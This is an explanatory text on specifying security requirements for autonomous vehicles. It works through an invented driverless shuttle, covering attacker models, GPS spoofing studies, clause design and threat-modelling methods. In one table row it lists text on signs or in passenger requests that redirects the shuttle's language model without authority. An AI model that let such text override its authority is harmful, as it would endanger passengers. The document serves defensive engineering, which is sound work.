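# Security requirements for autonomous systems: specifying protection against adversarial interference

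## Requirements, specifications and deliberate interference

*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) defines an autonomous system as one that can take actions with little or no human supervision. Driverless vehicles, delivery drones, warehouse robots and software agents all fit this definition. Such a system's actions depend on what it senses, the messages it receives and the software it runs. A person who can tamper with any of these can make the system act wrongly or stop it. Adversarial interference is deliberate action of this kind, by a person or a program.

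A security requirement states what must stay true in the world despite deliberate interference. Writing one takes some care, because in everyday speech people don't usually distinguish between what they want from a system and what the system itself has to do. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system is for, makes this distinction.

### Assumptions, specification and requirement

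A requirement describes what must be true in the world once the system is in use. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) illustrates this with a lift. The customer wants the lift to come to the floor where somebody has pressed the button, but the control computer can only switch a motor on and off, set the motor's direction and read sensors in the shaft. A specification describes what the system must do at interfaces like these so that the requirement holds.

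The engineer has to know the facts about the building that connect the motor switch to the lift's arrival. Jackson lists several. The sensor at a floor is on while the car is anywhere between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inch above it. When the motor stops, a rising car coasts another 8 inches. So the computer should run the motor upwards, wait for the sensor to come on and switch the motor off. The car is then 8.25 inches below the floor, rises 8 more and stops 0.25 inch below it. If wear in the machinery let the car coast 20 inches, the same program would still meet its specification, but the car would stop nearly a foot too high.

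Facts of this sort are domain assumptions: things that the engineer takes to be true of the environment and on which the specification relies. Pamela Zave and Jackson set out how the three kinds of statement fit together in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). The usual notation is

K, S ⊢ R

where K stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The sign ⊢ means that R follows from K and S by logic. Some authors use another letter for K, but the relation is the same. Jackson insists that the engineer must be able to deduce R with no further knowledge of the environment. This strictness is useful for security, since every fact on which the argument depends has to appear in K, where somebody can ask who might be able to falsify it.

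The relation also implies that if a system met its specification but the requirement failed, at least one statement in K was false.

### The shuttle

The example from here on is an invented driverless shuttle bus, and all its figures are illustrative. It carries passengers along a fixed route at up to 30 km/h, or about 8.3 metres per second. It works out its position using a satellite receiver, sensors that count the turns of the wheels, and a lidar (a laser scanner) whose measurements the software matches to a stored map. Cameras detect people, vehicles and signs. Radio links connect the shuttle to a control centre and to roadside equipment such as traffic lights. The manufacturer sends software updates remotely. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, reads signs and passengers' requests.

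The shuttle is 2 m wide and its lane is 3 m wide, which leaves 0.5 m on each side. Suppose that the requirement R is that no part of the shuttle leaves the lane. An engineer might write the specification S as follows: the software shall steer so that the computed position of the shuttle's centre stays within 0.2 m of the middle of the lane. This is not enough by itself, because the computed position may be wrong. K therefore has to contain the assumption that the computed position is never more than 0.3 m to the left or right of the true one. Then

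distance of the shuttle from the middle of the lane ≤ 0.3 m + 0.2 m = 0.5 m

and a shuttle that points straight along the lane stays inside it, with nothing to spare.

If somebody sends false satellite signals that shift the computed position 0.8 m to the left, the software steers right until the computed position is back in the middle of the lane. The real shuttle is then 0.8 m too far right, and its side is 0.3 m over the line. The steering software has met S the whole time. The assumption about position has failed, and so has the simpler assumption it depends on, that signals which look like satellite signals come from satellites.

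### Accidents and attackers

Assumptions also fail without an attacker. In *From Worlds to Machines*, Axel van Lamsweerde describes a serious incident that followed an Airbus A320's landing at Warsaw on a rainy day. The cause may have been an unstated assumption in the braking logic that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. When a plane aquaplanes, it moves without its wheels turning. His other example is a handbrake controller that releases the brake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to leave. On a hot day, the air conditioning starts, which speeds up the engine and releases the brake.

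Van Lamsweerde recommends that engineers look for such cases beforehand by negating each assumption and looking for circumstances that would make the negation true. For security, he adds, they must extend the world they describe to include malicious components, but he leaves open how far. Threat analysis methods help engineers decide this systematically, for example whether the designers of a handbrake controller should consider car thieves.

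An accident, like the air conditioning, breaks K by chance, but an attacker, like the thief, chooses which part of K to break and when. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts Murphy's computer, which suffers random faults, with Satan's computer (a phrase from Ross Anderson and Roger Needham), where an intelligent adversary tries to cause the worst failure at the worst time. The timing can matter as much as the target. Hamad and Steinhorst (2023), in *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design*, point out that a compromised satellite receiver poses a different risk in a parked car than in one on a motorway. An attacker can wait until the car is on the motorway, while a random fault is just as likely to occur when it is parked.

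This is why failure probabilities measured in normal use do not carry over. If K consists of the statements K₁ to Kₙ and the system meets S, then

P(R fails) ≤ P(K₁ is false) + … + P(Kₙ is false)

and a safety engineer can estimate the terms on the right from past operation. Say that the satellite position is badly wrong in one hour out of 10,000, and the lidar position likewise. If the two faults are independent, both sources are wrong in one hour out of 100 million, which sounds excellent. But neither number tells the engineer anything about an hour in which somebody with a transmitter has decided to act. The inequality still holds in that hour. The old estimates no longer belong in it, and the engineer needs to know what the attacker can reach.

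The multiplication is also doubtful, because it assumes independence and one person may falsify both sources at once. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, warn that security considerations are likely to challenge the independence of safety barriers. In their account, the hazards stay the same when an attacker is considered, but the judgement of how likely each hazard is to lead to an accident changes. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (2022) gives the example of a car's headlamp system, whose parts exchange messages over a shared network. The network very rarely fails by itself, but an intruder with access to it can easily disable it.

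In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) measured how much an attacker gains by choosing when to attack. They studied the positioning software of Baidu Apollo, a Chinese driverless taxi system, which combines satellite positions with lidar and motion sensors. Engineers generally expected this combination to defeat spoofing, the sending of false signals that a receiver takes for genuine ones, and it mostly did. Shen and colleagues computed the largest sideways error that spoofing could cause in recorded sensor data. The error stayed below 50 cm in 71% of the results, and pushing the vehicle off the road took more than 90 cm.

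In a few cases, however, the error grew exponentially and passed 2 m. These cases occurred when the software's position estimate was uncertain, for instance because of sensor noise. The software gives a new measurement more weight when its existing estimate is uncertain, so the false signal came to dominate, and the software eventually rejected the genuine sources as outliers. Given two minutes, an attack that waited for such a period produced enough error to put the vehicle off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%.

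Those rates come from replaying six recordings with the best attack settings for each. With settings that the attacker had to find beforehand, average success was 84.2% and 80.7%. Even these lower rates are far from what someone would expect from the 71% if they assumed that attacks arrive at random moments. The shuttle's lane also leaves a smaller margin for error, at half a metre.

In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) search simulated traffic scenes for cases where an automatic braking system violates its requirement, and set aside as spurious the failures that occur outside the conditions for which the designers intended the system. This is sensible for weather, because an operator can keep the vehicle in the depot when fog is extreme. It would be a mistake to apply the same filter to attacks, because the excluded scenes are a good place for an attacker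 to look and an operator cannot schedule the service around an attack.

K therefore has to contain an attacker bound, a stated limit such as one falsified position source out of three. It cannot exclude attackers altogether, and no specification would hold against an attacker who controls everything. Bloomfield and colleagues note that safety arguments often leave the environment implicit, and they ask for explicit assumptions about who the attackers are and what resources they have.

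### Security, safety, reliability and robustness

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. Reliability is continuity of correct service. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Security combines confidentiality (no unauthorised disclosure of information), integrity (no unauthorised alteration of the system) and availability (readiness to serve authorised users). Robustness is a looser term. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) uses it for the ability to cope with uncertainty in the environment.

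A system can have one of these properties and lack another. A shuttle that breaks down every morning in the depot is unreliable but safe. A shuttle that runs for a year without a fault has been reliable, but it is insecure if it would obey steering commands from anyone with a suitable radio. A camera system that recognises stop signs in snow and low sun is robust to weather, but this is weak evidence that it would withstand a sticker designed to mislead it, because an attacker can search for the pattern that works best.

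Bloomfield and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that safety protects the environment from the system and security protects the system from the environment. In vehicles the two overlap. *MISRA C, for Security's Sake!* (2017) cites Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, who interfered with the safety functions of a Jeep Cherokee, as proof that an insecure car can be unsafe. The overlap is only partial, since a leak of passengers' travel records is a security failure but doesn't injure anyone.

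Safety and security can also conflict. Engineers usually give an autonomous vehicle a safe fallback state, such as a controlled stop, for when it can no longer do its task securely. The University of York's *Impact of security on safety* points out that an attacker could use falsified data to trigger a vehicle's emergency brake at a chosen moment, and that the centre of a junction is a hazardous place to stop. If the shuttle stops whenever two position sources disagree, anyone who can disturb one source can stop it there. The requirement should therefore specify where and how the shuttle stops, as well as requiring it to stop. Guidance on arguing for both properties together is still fairly new. *Security Informed Safety* (2025), from the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), gives the lack of advice on structuring a joint argument as the reason for its own framework.

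### Where an attacker can enter

An autonomous system runs in a loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and each action changes what it senses next. In the shuttle, sensing covers the three position sources and the cameras. Deciding includes recognising objects, working out the position and planning a path, and acting means steering, braking and driving the motor. An error in one part of the loop spreads to others. Shen and colleagues describe how the computed position feeds obstacle detection, route planning and vehicle control, so a false position affects all three even if each works perfectly.

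The shuttle has five kinds of entry point, and each corresponds to assumptions that an engineer could easily leave unstated.

| Entry point | What the attacker changes | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Signals that reach the receiver, the lidar or the cameras | Signals that look like satellite signals come from satellites |
| Learned models | The scene in front of the camera, or the examples from which a model learned | Signs on the route resemble the signs in the training data, and nobody has tampered with that data |
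| Messages | The content, sender or timing of radio messages | A message in the control centre's name comes from the control centre, and on time |
| Software | Programs on board, or updates on their way there | The shuttle runs only software that its operator has approved |
| Instructions | Text that the language model reads | Words on a sign or in a passenger's request cannot redirect the shuttle without authority |

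An attacker can interfere with a system without falsifying data. Jamming drowns out a signal so that the system cannot receive it, which breaks the assumption that a signal will be available. An attacker can also delay messages without altering them, as Hamad and Steinhorst describe for the protocols that synchronize the clocks of connected machines. Some attacks bypass the sensors. In the University of York's example, falsified data sent to the planning software could drive a vehicle into obstacles that its lidar had correctly detected. Hamad and Steinhorst estimate that an autonomous vehicle has 70 to 100 control units and more than 100 million lines of code, from many companies, so the assumption about approved software covers a great deal of third-party code.

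Most of these weaknesses also exist in ordinary cars, but autonomy removes the person between the false input and the action. When a navigation device directs a driver into a canal, the driver sees the water and does not turn. The device's designers relied on this, whether or not they wrote it down. Van Lamsweerde uses the term "expectation" for such an assumption, which prescribes behaviour, here the driver's, that the machine cannot enforce. The shuttle has no driver, so K no longer includes this expectation, and R no longer follows unless S is extended to compensate. The software itself then has to compare its sources, detect that something is wrong and reach a fallback state.

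Hamad and Steinhorst also conclude that a system without a human in the loop must itself be aware of possible attacks. Staff in a control centre can take over only part of the driver's role. The connection may be poor, or the attacker may have cut it, and dealing with a security incident can take days or weeks. Even if an operator needs only ten seconds to understand an alarm and press a button, a shuttle at full speed travels another 83 metres in that time.

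## Describing the attacker and writing the clause

A driverless shuttle has to respond to an attack by itself, so its engineers must decide on the response beforehand and write it down. The sentence "the shuttle shall be secure" doesn't help them, because a tester can't tell from it which attacks to try or when to stop. In *Security Requirements Engineering*, Haley, Laney and colleagues (2008) trace the difficulty to the habit of describing security as a set of bad things to prevent. To confirm that something never happens, a tester would have to show that there are no counterexamples, which is very difficult and perhaps impossible. Haley and colleagues prefer requirements that state what is to happen in a given situation, because a system either meets such a requirement or fails it.

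The situation has to include an attacker. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy* audits 12 studies that proposed ways to derive encryption keys from biological data. Of the 24 security claims it examined, 14 had no support and 10 had only partial support. One recurring reason was a missing attacker model. Several studies had shown that their output looked random, but an attacker might still be able to reproduce it.

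### Assuming too little and assuming too much

No system can meet a clause that has to hold against every attacker. Abeywickrama and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a warehouse robot that is required never to hit a wall. The engineers use synthesis, which automatically builds control software from a specification if any software can satisfy it. Without assumptions about the environment, the synthesis program has to allow for walls that move and hit the robot. No software can prevent that, so the program reports that no valid design exists. Once the engineers add the assumption that walls cannot move, it produces a design. People rarely write such an assumption down because it is common sense.

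No shuttle can meet a clause requiring it to stay in its lane whatever an attacker does, because an attacker who has taken over the steering motor can steer it out of the lane.

The warehouse example comes from *On the Software Engineering Challenges of Applying Reactive Synthesis to Robotics* (2018) by Maoz and Ringert, whose students built about ten Lego robots this way. One, a forklift, needed the assumption that a loading station does not disappear while the forklift is standing at it. The engineers also considered assuming that the forklift always finds a station eventually. Together, the two assumptions create a loophole because the forklift can make the second one false by stopping forever at a place with no station, after which the specification requires nothing of it. An attacker bound should therefore never depend on something that the system itself can make false.

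Each assumption may also exclude the attack that somebody will carry out. Haley and colleagues ran into this error in a project on air traffic control. Aircraft worked out their position by satellite and broadcast it about once a second, but nothing in the message proved which aircraft had sent it. To catch false reports, the team added a check that locates the transmitter by comparing when a broadcast arrives at several ground receivers.

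The check assumes that the transmitter is in the aircraft it names. A small plane could accompany a large one and broadcast in its place while the large one diverted, or someone could put a series of transmitters in cars. The check also assumes that the receivers' clocks agree. Primary radar, which picks up reflections from the aircraft itself, seemed to answer these objections. Haley and colleagues remark that cars and roads are not normally part of an air traffic problem, and that experts sometimes left an assumption unquestioned because the equipment had always behaved that way, while outsiders were more likely to ask why.

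A mathematical proof of security covers only the attacks in its model. *Status Report on the First Round*, about the US government's competition for a new encryption standard, describes DFC, a cipher whose designers had proved it secure against certain attacks within a mathematical model. Other researchers applied attacks from outside the model to reduced versions of the cipher. These attacks did not break the full cipher, but the designers conceded that such proofs don't guarantee security outside their domain.

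*The HACMS program* gives a similar example from software, which shows why an attacker who reads a proof will do best to start with its assumptions. John Regehr, a programming language researcher, tested many compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. One of them, CompCert, came with a proof of correctness. He found bugs in a part of CompCert that the proof did not cover and in the hardware description that the proof relied on. In the part that the proof did cover, testing for about six years of processor time found no errors of the kind he found in every other compiler.

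### The dimensions of an attacker

Engineers have no standard way to describe an attacker. *An Attacker Modeling Framework for the Assessment of Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2020) notes this and cites a literature review that reduced most of the attackers in earlier research to six profiles built from 29 properties. *Cyber-Physical Energy Systems Security* (2021) uses four dimensions: knowledge, resources, access and specificity, meaning whether the attacker wants one particular result. Six dimensions are enough for the shuttle. The right-hand column gives illustrative limits for an invented opponent, the roadside attacker.

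| Dimension | What the engineer decides | Roadside attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What result does the attacker want? | Any result, including harm to passengers |
| Access | Where can the attacker get to? | Public places within 100 m of the route, but not the depot or the inside of the shuttle's casing |
| Knowledge | What does the attacker know about the design? | Everything except the secret keys |
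| Equipment | What can the attacker use? | Radio transmitters |
| Time | How long can the attacker prepare and act, and how many failed attempts can they afford? | Unlimited preparation, 10 minutes of transmission per journey, any number of attempts |
| Components controlled | How many parts can the attacker falsify at once? | One position source out of three |

Leaving the attacker's goal unspecified is usually safer. Haley and colleagues point out that an attacker's gain need not match the victim's loss. Robert Morris released the Internet Worm apparently as an experiment, without serious malice, but it did millions of dollars of damage. An engineer can work out what harm a false position would do without knowing the attacker's motive.

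Limits on the attacker's knowledge and time need more suspicion. *Cyber-Physical Energy Systems Security* allows for attackers with full, partial or no knowledge of a system, but a shuttle may be in service for years, and people can learn a good deal about it by watching it, buying parts or talking to former staff. The spoofing attack that Shen and colleagues studied had two minutes to succeed. A one-minute limit would have looked reasonable and might have excluded that attack.

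The table covers only one type of attacker. In *Evaluating Vulnerabilities of Connected Vehicles Under Cyber Attacks by Attack-Defense Tree*, Mollah, Wang and Fang (2025) distinguish external attackers from internal ones, who already have legitimate access or have taken over a part of the vehicle. They also distinguish passive attackers, who only listen, from active ones. The roadside attacker is external and active. A dishonest mechanic in the depot would need their own description and clauses.

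*An Attacker Modeling Framework for the Assessment of Cyber-Physical Systems Security* suggests giving each of the six profiles a probability, since nobody knows which attacker a system will face. These probabilities may help an operator decide which protections to pay for first. They don't belong in a clause, because a shuttle could do well on average across the profiles and still fail every time against the most capable attacker.

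### The Dolev-Yao attacker and its physical extension

The best-known attacker model in computer security goes back to a 1983 paper by Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao. The Dolev-Yao attacker controls the whole network, so they can read, delete and replay any message, and send new ones in anybody's name. But they cannot break the cryptography, so they can decrypt a message only if they have the key.

Rocchetto and Tippenhauer (2016), in *CPDY*, set out the attacker's abilities as rules about a set of messages. Let D be everything the attacker knows, beginning with their own keys and all the traffic on the network, and let {m}ₖ stand for message m encrypted with a shared key k. Two of the rules are

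if m ∈ D and k ∈ D, then {m}ₖ ∈ D

if {m}ₖ ∈ D and k ∈ D, then m ∈ D

The first rule lets the attacker encrypt and the second lets them decrypt. Further rules let them join messages, take them apart and use public-key encryption. D is the smallest set that satisfies all the rules, so it contains exactly what the attacker can work out.

Suppose the control centre sends the shuttle an encrypted order to leave a stop. Without k, the attacker cannot read the order or compose a new one. But {m}ₖ is in D, because it crossed the network, so they can record it and send it again tomorrow. They can also delete it, so a clause against this attacker cannot require that orders arrive. It has to state what the shuttle does when it receives an old order and when no order arrives.

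Mollah and colleagues assume a Dolev-Yao attacker for connected vehicles and also warn about stolen certificates, the digital credentials that identify vehicles and roadside equipment. A thief doesn't need to break any cryptography, because the stolen key is in D, the set of what the attacker knows, from the beginning, and the model's ordinary rules let the thief produce messages that pass as genuine. An engineer who uses this model has to list the keys that are outside D and explain what stops the attacker from getting them.

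The model also covers only messages. Rocchetto and Tippenhauer demonstrate the consequence with a water tank based on part of a real test plant. Water enters through a motorised valve, and a pump takes it out through a second, manual valve. The researchers described the tank and the attacker to an analysis program, which searched for ways to make the tank overflow or burst.

In one version, a central computer closes the inflow valve when it receives a message that the tank is full. The program found the obvious attack of deleting that message. In another version, the tank's own controller closes the valve, and no message crosses the network. The program found no attack on this version, although anyone standing beside the tank could open the inflow valve and shut the other one.

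Rocchetto and Tippenhauer then added physical rules. Each rule gives the result of an action open to an attacker with a certain property, such as being on site or owning a particular tool. With a rule that a person on site can turn the valves, the program found the overflow. With a further rule that such a person can heat the tank, it found that rising pressure would burst the tank. The network-only attacker succeeded in one case out of three and the extended attacker in all three.

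They call the valve result unsurprising, and the heating result isn't surprising either, since they wrote the heating rule themselves. The program only combines abilities that somebody has already listed, so it cannot introduce a new one such as the blowtorch.

Even so, rules of this kind are a good way to check the last row of the shuttle's table. A person near the route with a radio transmitter can falsify the satellite position. If a suitable laser can falsify the lidar position, the same person could bring both devices and falsify two of the three sources. The bound of one source holds only because the equipment row is limited to radio transmitters, and that assumption may exclude the real attack. The engineers can widen the bound and pay for a stronger design. Otherwise they should record the laser as a residual risk, which is one that remains after the system meets all its clauses and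 that a named person has accepted.

### The six parts of a clause

A security clause states in one testable sentence what the system shall do when a specified attacker interferes with it. It has six parts: the attacker bound, the operating conditions, the property to be preserved, the time allowed for detection, the fallback state and the evidence required. Suppose the first draft of the shuttle's clause reads "the shuttle's positioning shall be protected against spoofing". The figures that follow are illustrative.

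The attacker bound, taken from the table, is that the roadside attacker falsifies any one of the three position sources. The bound uses "any" because the engineers don't choose which source the attacker falsifies.

The operating conditions in the clause should cover every condition in which the shuttle carries passengers, not just "in normal weather and with good satellite reception", because an attacker can wait until the software is uncertain of its position, as Shen and colleagues found. If the clause leaves out heavy rain, the operator has to keep the shuttle in the depot during heavy rain.

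The property kept is that no part of the shuttle leaves its lane. The draft spoke of protecting the positioning, but passengers are not hurt by a wrong number in a computer. Stating the property in terms of the lane also shows how much error the design can tolerate. The original design used up the whole 0.5 m on each side, 0.2 m for steering and 0.3 m for ordinary error in the computed position. Say that better sensors reduce the ordinary error to 0.1 m. Then

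0.5 m − 0.2 m − 0.1 m = 0.2 m

is left for the error that an attacker causes.

The time allowed for detection follows from this figure. Suppose that the software never lets a position source shift the computed position sideways by more than 0.1 m per second. A fast attack then uses up the 0.2 m in two seconds. It is better to start the clock when the false source has shifted the computed position by 0.1 m. The software then has one second to stop using that source, and the attacker gains at most another 0.1 m. A deadline of two seconds from the start of the attack would be a mistake, because an attacker might shift the position by only 1 cm per second, and nobody could tell the resulting 2 cm error from noise. Detection at 0.1 m is still demanding, since the shift is no larger than the software's ordinary error. If the sensors cannot detect such a shift, the shuttle needs better ones or a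 wider lane.

The clause doesn't require the system to keep false signals out. Haley and colleagues describe relaxing a requirement in this way. When prevention is impossible or too expensive, the people responsible may decide to detect a breach and recover from it instead, replacing the original requirement with new ones.

The fallback state is a controlled stop outside any junction. Braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, which is gentle enough for standing passengers, the shuttle needs about 23 m to stop from full speed. If the alarm comes when the shuttle is just under 23 m from a junction, it has to drive through and stop on the other side. With a junction 15 m wide and a shuttle 5 m long, it travels 23 + 15 + 5 = 43 m after the alarm, so the clause allows 45 m.

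Specifying a fallback state also limits the damage when the attacker exceeds the bound. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) discusses specifications of the form "if the assumptions hold, the system meets its guarantees", using the example of a flight control system built for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. When the 101st plane arrives, the assumption is false, and software that stopped serving every plane would still satisfy the specification. Bloem and colleagues want systems to keep meeting their guarantees as well as they can. If an attacker falsifies two of the shuttle's sources in the same way, the software will probably discard the genuine one and follow the false pair out of the lane, but the shuttle will at least be braking, because the clause requires a stop whenever the software discards a source.

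The last part is the evidence. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* describes a claim as something that people can evaluate for truth and support with objective evidence. For the shuttle, the evidence could come from 300 trials on a closed track, where instruments record the true position and testers who know the design choose the source, moment and speed of the attack. If an attack worked in 1% of attempts, the chance of 300 trials without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The calculation covers only the kinds of attack the testers try, so the manufacturer should also give a written argument for each assumption.

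The full clause reads:

> When the roadside attacker falsifies any one of the three position sources, in any conditions in which the shuttle carries passengers, no part of the shuttle shall leave its lane. The shuttle shall stop using the false source within 1 second of that source shifting the computed position by 0.1 m, and shall then stop in its lane, outside any junction, within a further 45 m. The manufacturer shall show that the shuttle meets these requirements by 300 track trials without a failure, with attacks chosen by testers who know the design, and by a written argument for each assumption.

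The clause is long, and an engineer may want to set it out as a list. But a tester can now plan a week's work from it, and a critic can see which numbers to dispute. The specification also needs an ordinary requirement that the shuttle run its service, because a shuttle that never left the depot would satisfy this clause.

### Outcome or mechanism

The clause specifies an outcome and leaves the method to the designers. It doesn't mention encryption, filters or a particular type of receiver. Firesmith (2003) argues for this approach in *Engineering Security Requirements*. In his view, the most common fault in security requirements is that writers accidentally specify mechanisms instead. For example, they ask for user names and passwords when they need the application to verify who its users are. This may prevent the security team from choosing something better, such as a fingerprint reader,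 and the people who write requirements often aren't qualified to make such choices. Where a law or contract demands a specific mechanism, Firesmith would record it as a design constraint, separate from the requirements. Modern Analyst's *Security Requirements Engineering* also lists confusing requirements with mechanisms among common project failings.

Haley and colleagues add that a requirement written as a mechanism omits the reason for it. They cite a model requirement in the international standard ISO 15408, under which the system must distribute cryptographic keys by a specified method. A reader learns how to protect something, but not what needs protecting or why.

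The spoofing attack on Baidu Apollo is also strong evidence that a system can have the required mechanism and still be vulnerable. Most engineers would have asked for a combination of sensors like Apollo's. Apollo would have passed an inspection against a clause requiring one, but the attack still worked.

Outcomes, however, are hard to test. An inspector can establish in an afternoon whether a shuttle compares its position sources, but cannot establish that nobody will push it out of its lane. Haley and colleagues, who agree with Firesmith about mechanisms, find this weakness in another of his examples. It requires an application to protect buyers' data from corruption by "unsophisticated attack" to a level of 99.99 percent. They ask what an unsophisticated attack is and what the percentage measures. If it is the share of attacks that fail, a tester would need about 30,000 trials without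 a successful attack to have the same confidence in that figure as the shuttle's 300 trials give for 99 percent.

Firesmith doesn't quite keep to his own rule, either. His examples for resisting infection require an application to scan all incoming data for known viruses and update its virus definitions daily. These are mechanisms, and an application could do both and still be infected by a previously unseen virus. He probably chose them because a tester would have had no practical way to check "shall not become infected".

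The six-part form partly answers this objection, because a stated attacker, a time limit and a number of trials give a tester something definite to measure. The form doesn't help when the trials are impossible. No test team can try every way of breaking a cipher, so a clause about messages has to rely on a cipher that specialists have studied for years, and can reasonably name one. Two machines that exchange messages also have to use the same protocol. Regulators similarly have to choose whether to require authenticated satellite signals or only a correct position.

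In such cases the engineers can follow Firesmith's exception and write the mechanism as a design constraint, with a note of the clause it serves. If somebody later breaks the cipher, the shuttle will still satisfy the constraint but no longer meet the clause, and the engineers can use the note to see which constraint to replace.

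## Deriving security requirements from threats

The shuttle's clause on false positions began with a threat that somebody had already thought of. The engineers also need to find threats that nobody has mentioned and decide which of them deserve a clause, which is called threat modelling. *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) describes this work through four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong with it, what to do about that, and whether the team has done enough. The main methods differ in where the analyst starts.

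### Starting from the system

Microsoft's STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat. The analyst draws a diagram of the system's parts and the data that flows between them, then asks whether each kind of threat could occur in each part.

| Kind of threat | Property it violates | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A transmitter imitates satellites |
| Tampering | Integrity | Somebody alters the stored map |
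| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An operator denies having ordered the shuttle to leave a stop |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Passengers' travel records leak |
| Denial of service | Availability | Somebody jams the link to the control centre |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A passenger's request takes effect as if the control centre had sent it |

The resulting list of threats still has to be turned into requirements. Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, note that the categories don't include specific attack methods. The categories also don't measure harm. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, give the example of a stolen diagnostic key, which may affect nobody's privacy but still lead to a serious safety problem. The list also depends on what the diagram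 includes. A software team that draws only its own programs and cables may leave out the satellites, and then nobody will ask whether an attacker could imitate them.

Misuse cases build on use cases, the short accounts many teams already write of a person getting something done with the system. The analyst adds accounts of a person doing harm, marks which use case each one threatens, and adds a further case that limits the damage. For example, in one use case a passenger asks the shuttle to wait for a friend. In the misuse case, somebody repeats this request at every stop until the shuttle can't keep to its timetable. In the response, the shuttle waits at most once per stop, for up to 30 seconds, which is already close to a requirement. *Industrial experiences with Misuse Cases*, a study of one software team, found the method easy to learn and use. However, it depends on the analyst imagining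 the misuser, and the format suits misuse through conversation better than attacks through radio signals.

### Starting from the harm

An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top. The analyst divides the goal into steps until each one is something a person could do. The attacker needs all the steps joined by AND, but only one of those joined by OR. If each step has a cost, the cost of an AND is the total cost of its branches, and the cost of an OR is the lowest cost among its branches.

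Suppose an attacker wants to push the shuttle out of its lane by giving it a false position. As an illustration, assume that falsifying satellite signals takes 2 days of work, falsifying lidar readings takes 10, and finding a place where the software's position estimate is usually uncertain takes 5. The attacker can falsify both sources, which takes 2 + 10 = 12 days, or falsify only the satellite signals at such a place, which takes 2 + 5 = 7. The easier attack therefore takes 7 days, and a better lidar would not change that unless it also reduced the uncertainty.

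The tree doesn't show a branch the analyst forgot, and its arithmetic can look more exact than it is. Mollah and colleagues add defences to the tree and give each step a vulnerability index from 0 (most secure) to 1. By their formula, a step whose only defence is a basic intrusion detector scores 0.4. Adding any second defence lowers the score to about 0.34, whether or not that defence would stop the attack.

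An analyst also has to decide which goals to put at the top. Van Lamsweerde (2004), in *Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models*, gets them by negating the system's own goals. He builds on the idea of an obstacle. A condition O obstructs a goal G if

O, Dom ⊨ ¬G  and  Dom ⊭ ¬O

where Dom stands for the known facts about the environment, ¬ means "not" and ⊨ means that the right side must be true if the left side is. So O would defeat the goal, and the known facts don't rule O out. An anti-goal is an obstacle that somebody wants to bring about. For each one, the analyst asks who would benefit, why they would want it and how they could achieve it. The analyst stops dividing an anti-goal when every remaining step is either within the attacker's power or a weakness in the software.

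Van Lamsweerde's main example is online banking, where no unauthorised person should know both the number and the PIN of an account. A thief can start from an account number and try PINs, or start from a PIN and try account numbers. Banks usually prevent the first attack by allowing only a few PIN entries, but this doesn't prevent the second, because the thief tries each account only once. If four-digit PINs were evenly spread, about one account in 10,000 would match the thief's PIN. Researchers had already reported a real attack of this kind. Van Lamsweerde's method produces a requirement against each version of the attack.

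The derivation is impressive, but the analyst had to supply the fact that one PIN can match many accounts. Van Lamsweerde had tried the method on only four cases, and he did not settle when the cycle of requirement, attack and countermeasure should end.

In STPA-Sec, which William Young and Nancy Leveson adapted from a safety method, the analyst first lists the losses to avoid, draws a diagram of what controls what, and considers each control action. An action may be unsafe because it is missing, happens when it shouldn't, comes too early or too late, or lasts too long or ends too soon. The shuttle might fail to brake for a pedestrian, brake in the middle of a junction, brake too late, or release the brake while passengers are getting off. Each of these gives a constraint, such as "the shuttle shall not stop in a junction". The analyst considers attackers only after this, by asking how interference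 could cause each unsafe action.

This order suits autonomous systems well because emergency braking at the junction appears on the list before anybody has thought of triggering it with false data. Leaks of travel records fit less easily, since they don't involve a control action going wrong. The method also doesn't rank its results.

### Checking that the requirements are enough

Haley and colleagues focus on whether the finished requirements achieve their purpose. They describe each threat as an action on an asset that causes harm, and write each requirement as a constraint on something the system does. In their example, the constraint is that a personnel system provides staff data only to members of the human resources department. They then try to prove from a description of the system's behavior that it meets this constraint.

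The first attempt fails because the system has no information about who is making the request. Adding a credential check makes a proof possible, but only on the premise that anyone with valid credentials works in human resources. That premise rests on trust assumptions, which are statements about the world that the analyst accepts without further support. The analyst looks for circumstances that would make the premise false, such as a dishonest member of the department. In response, Haley and colleagues add requirements that the system log every use of the credentials and email the director when somebody uses them outside the department.

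In their air traffic project, this search produced 12 ways the argument could fail, which involved sabotage, denial of service or deliberately false reports. Some of the team wanted to skip the proof and go straight to these objections, which people enjoyed discussing, but they needed the proof to identify the assumptions to question. The team also tended to deal with objections one at a time. Haley and colleagues concluded that it should have considered the jamming of aircraft broadcasts, clock signals and satellite signals together, and the shuttle's engineers should also consider such attacks in combination.

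### The ISO/SAE 21434 analysis

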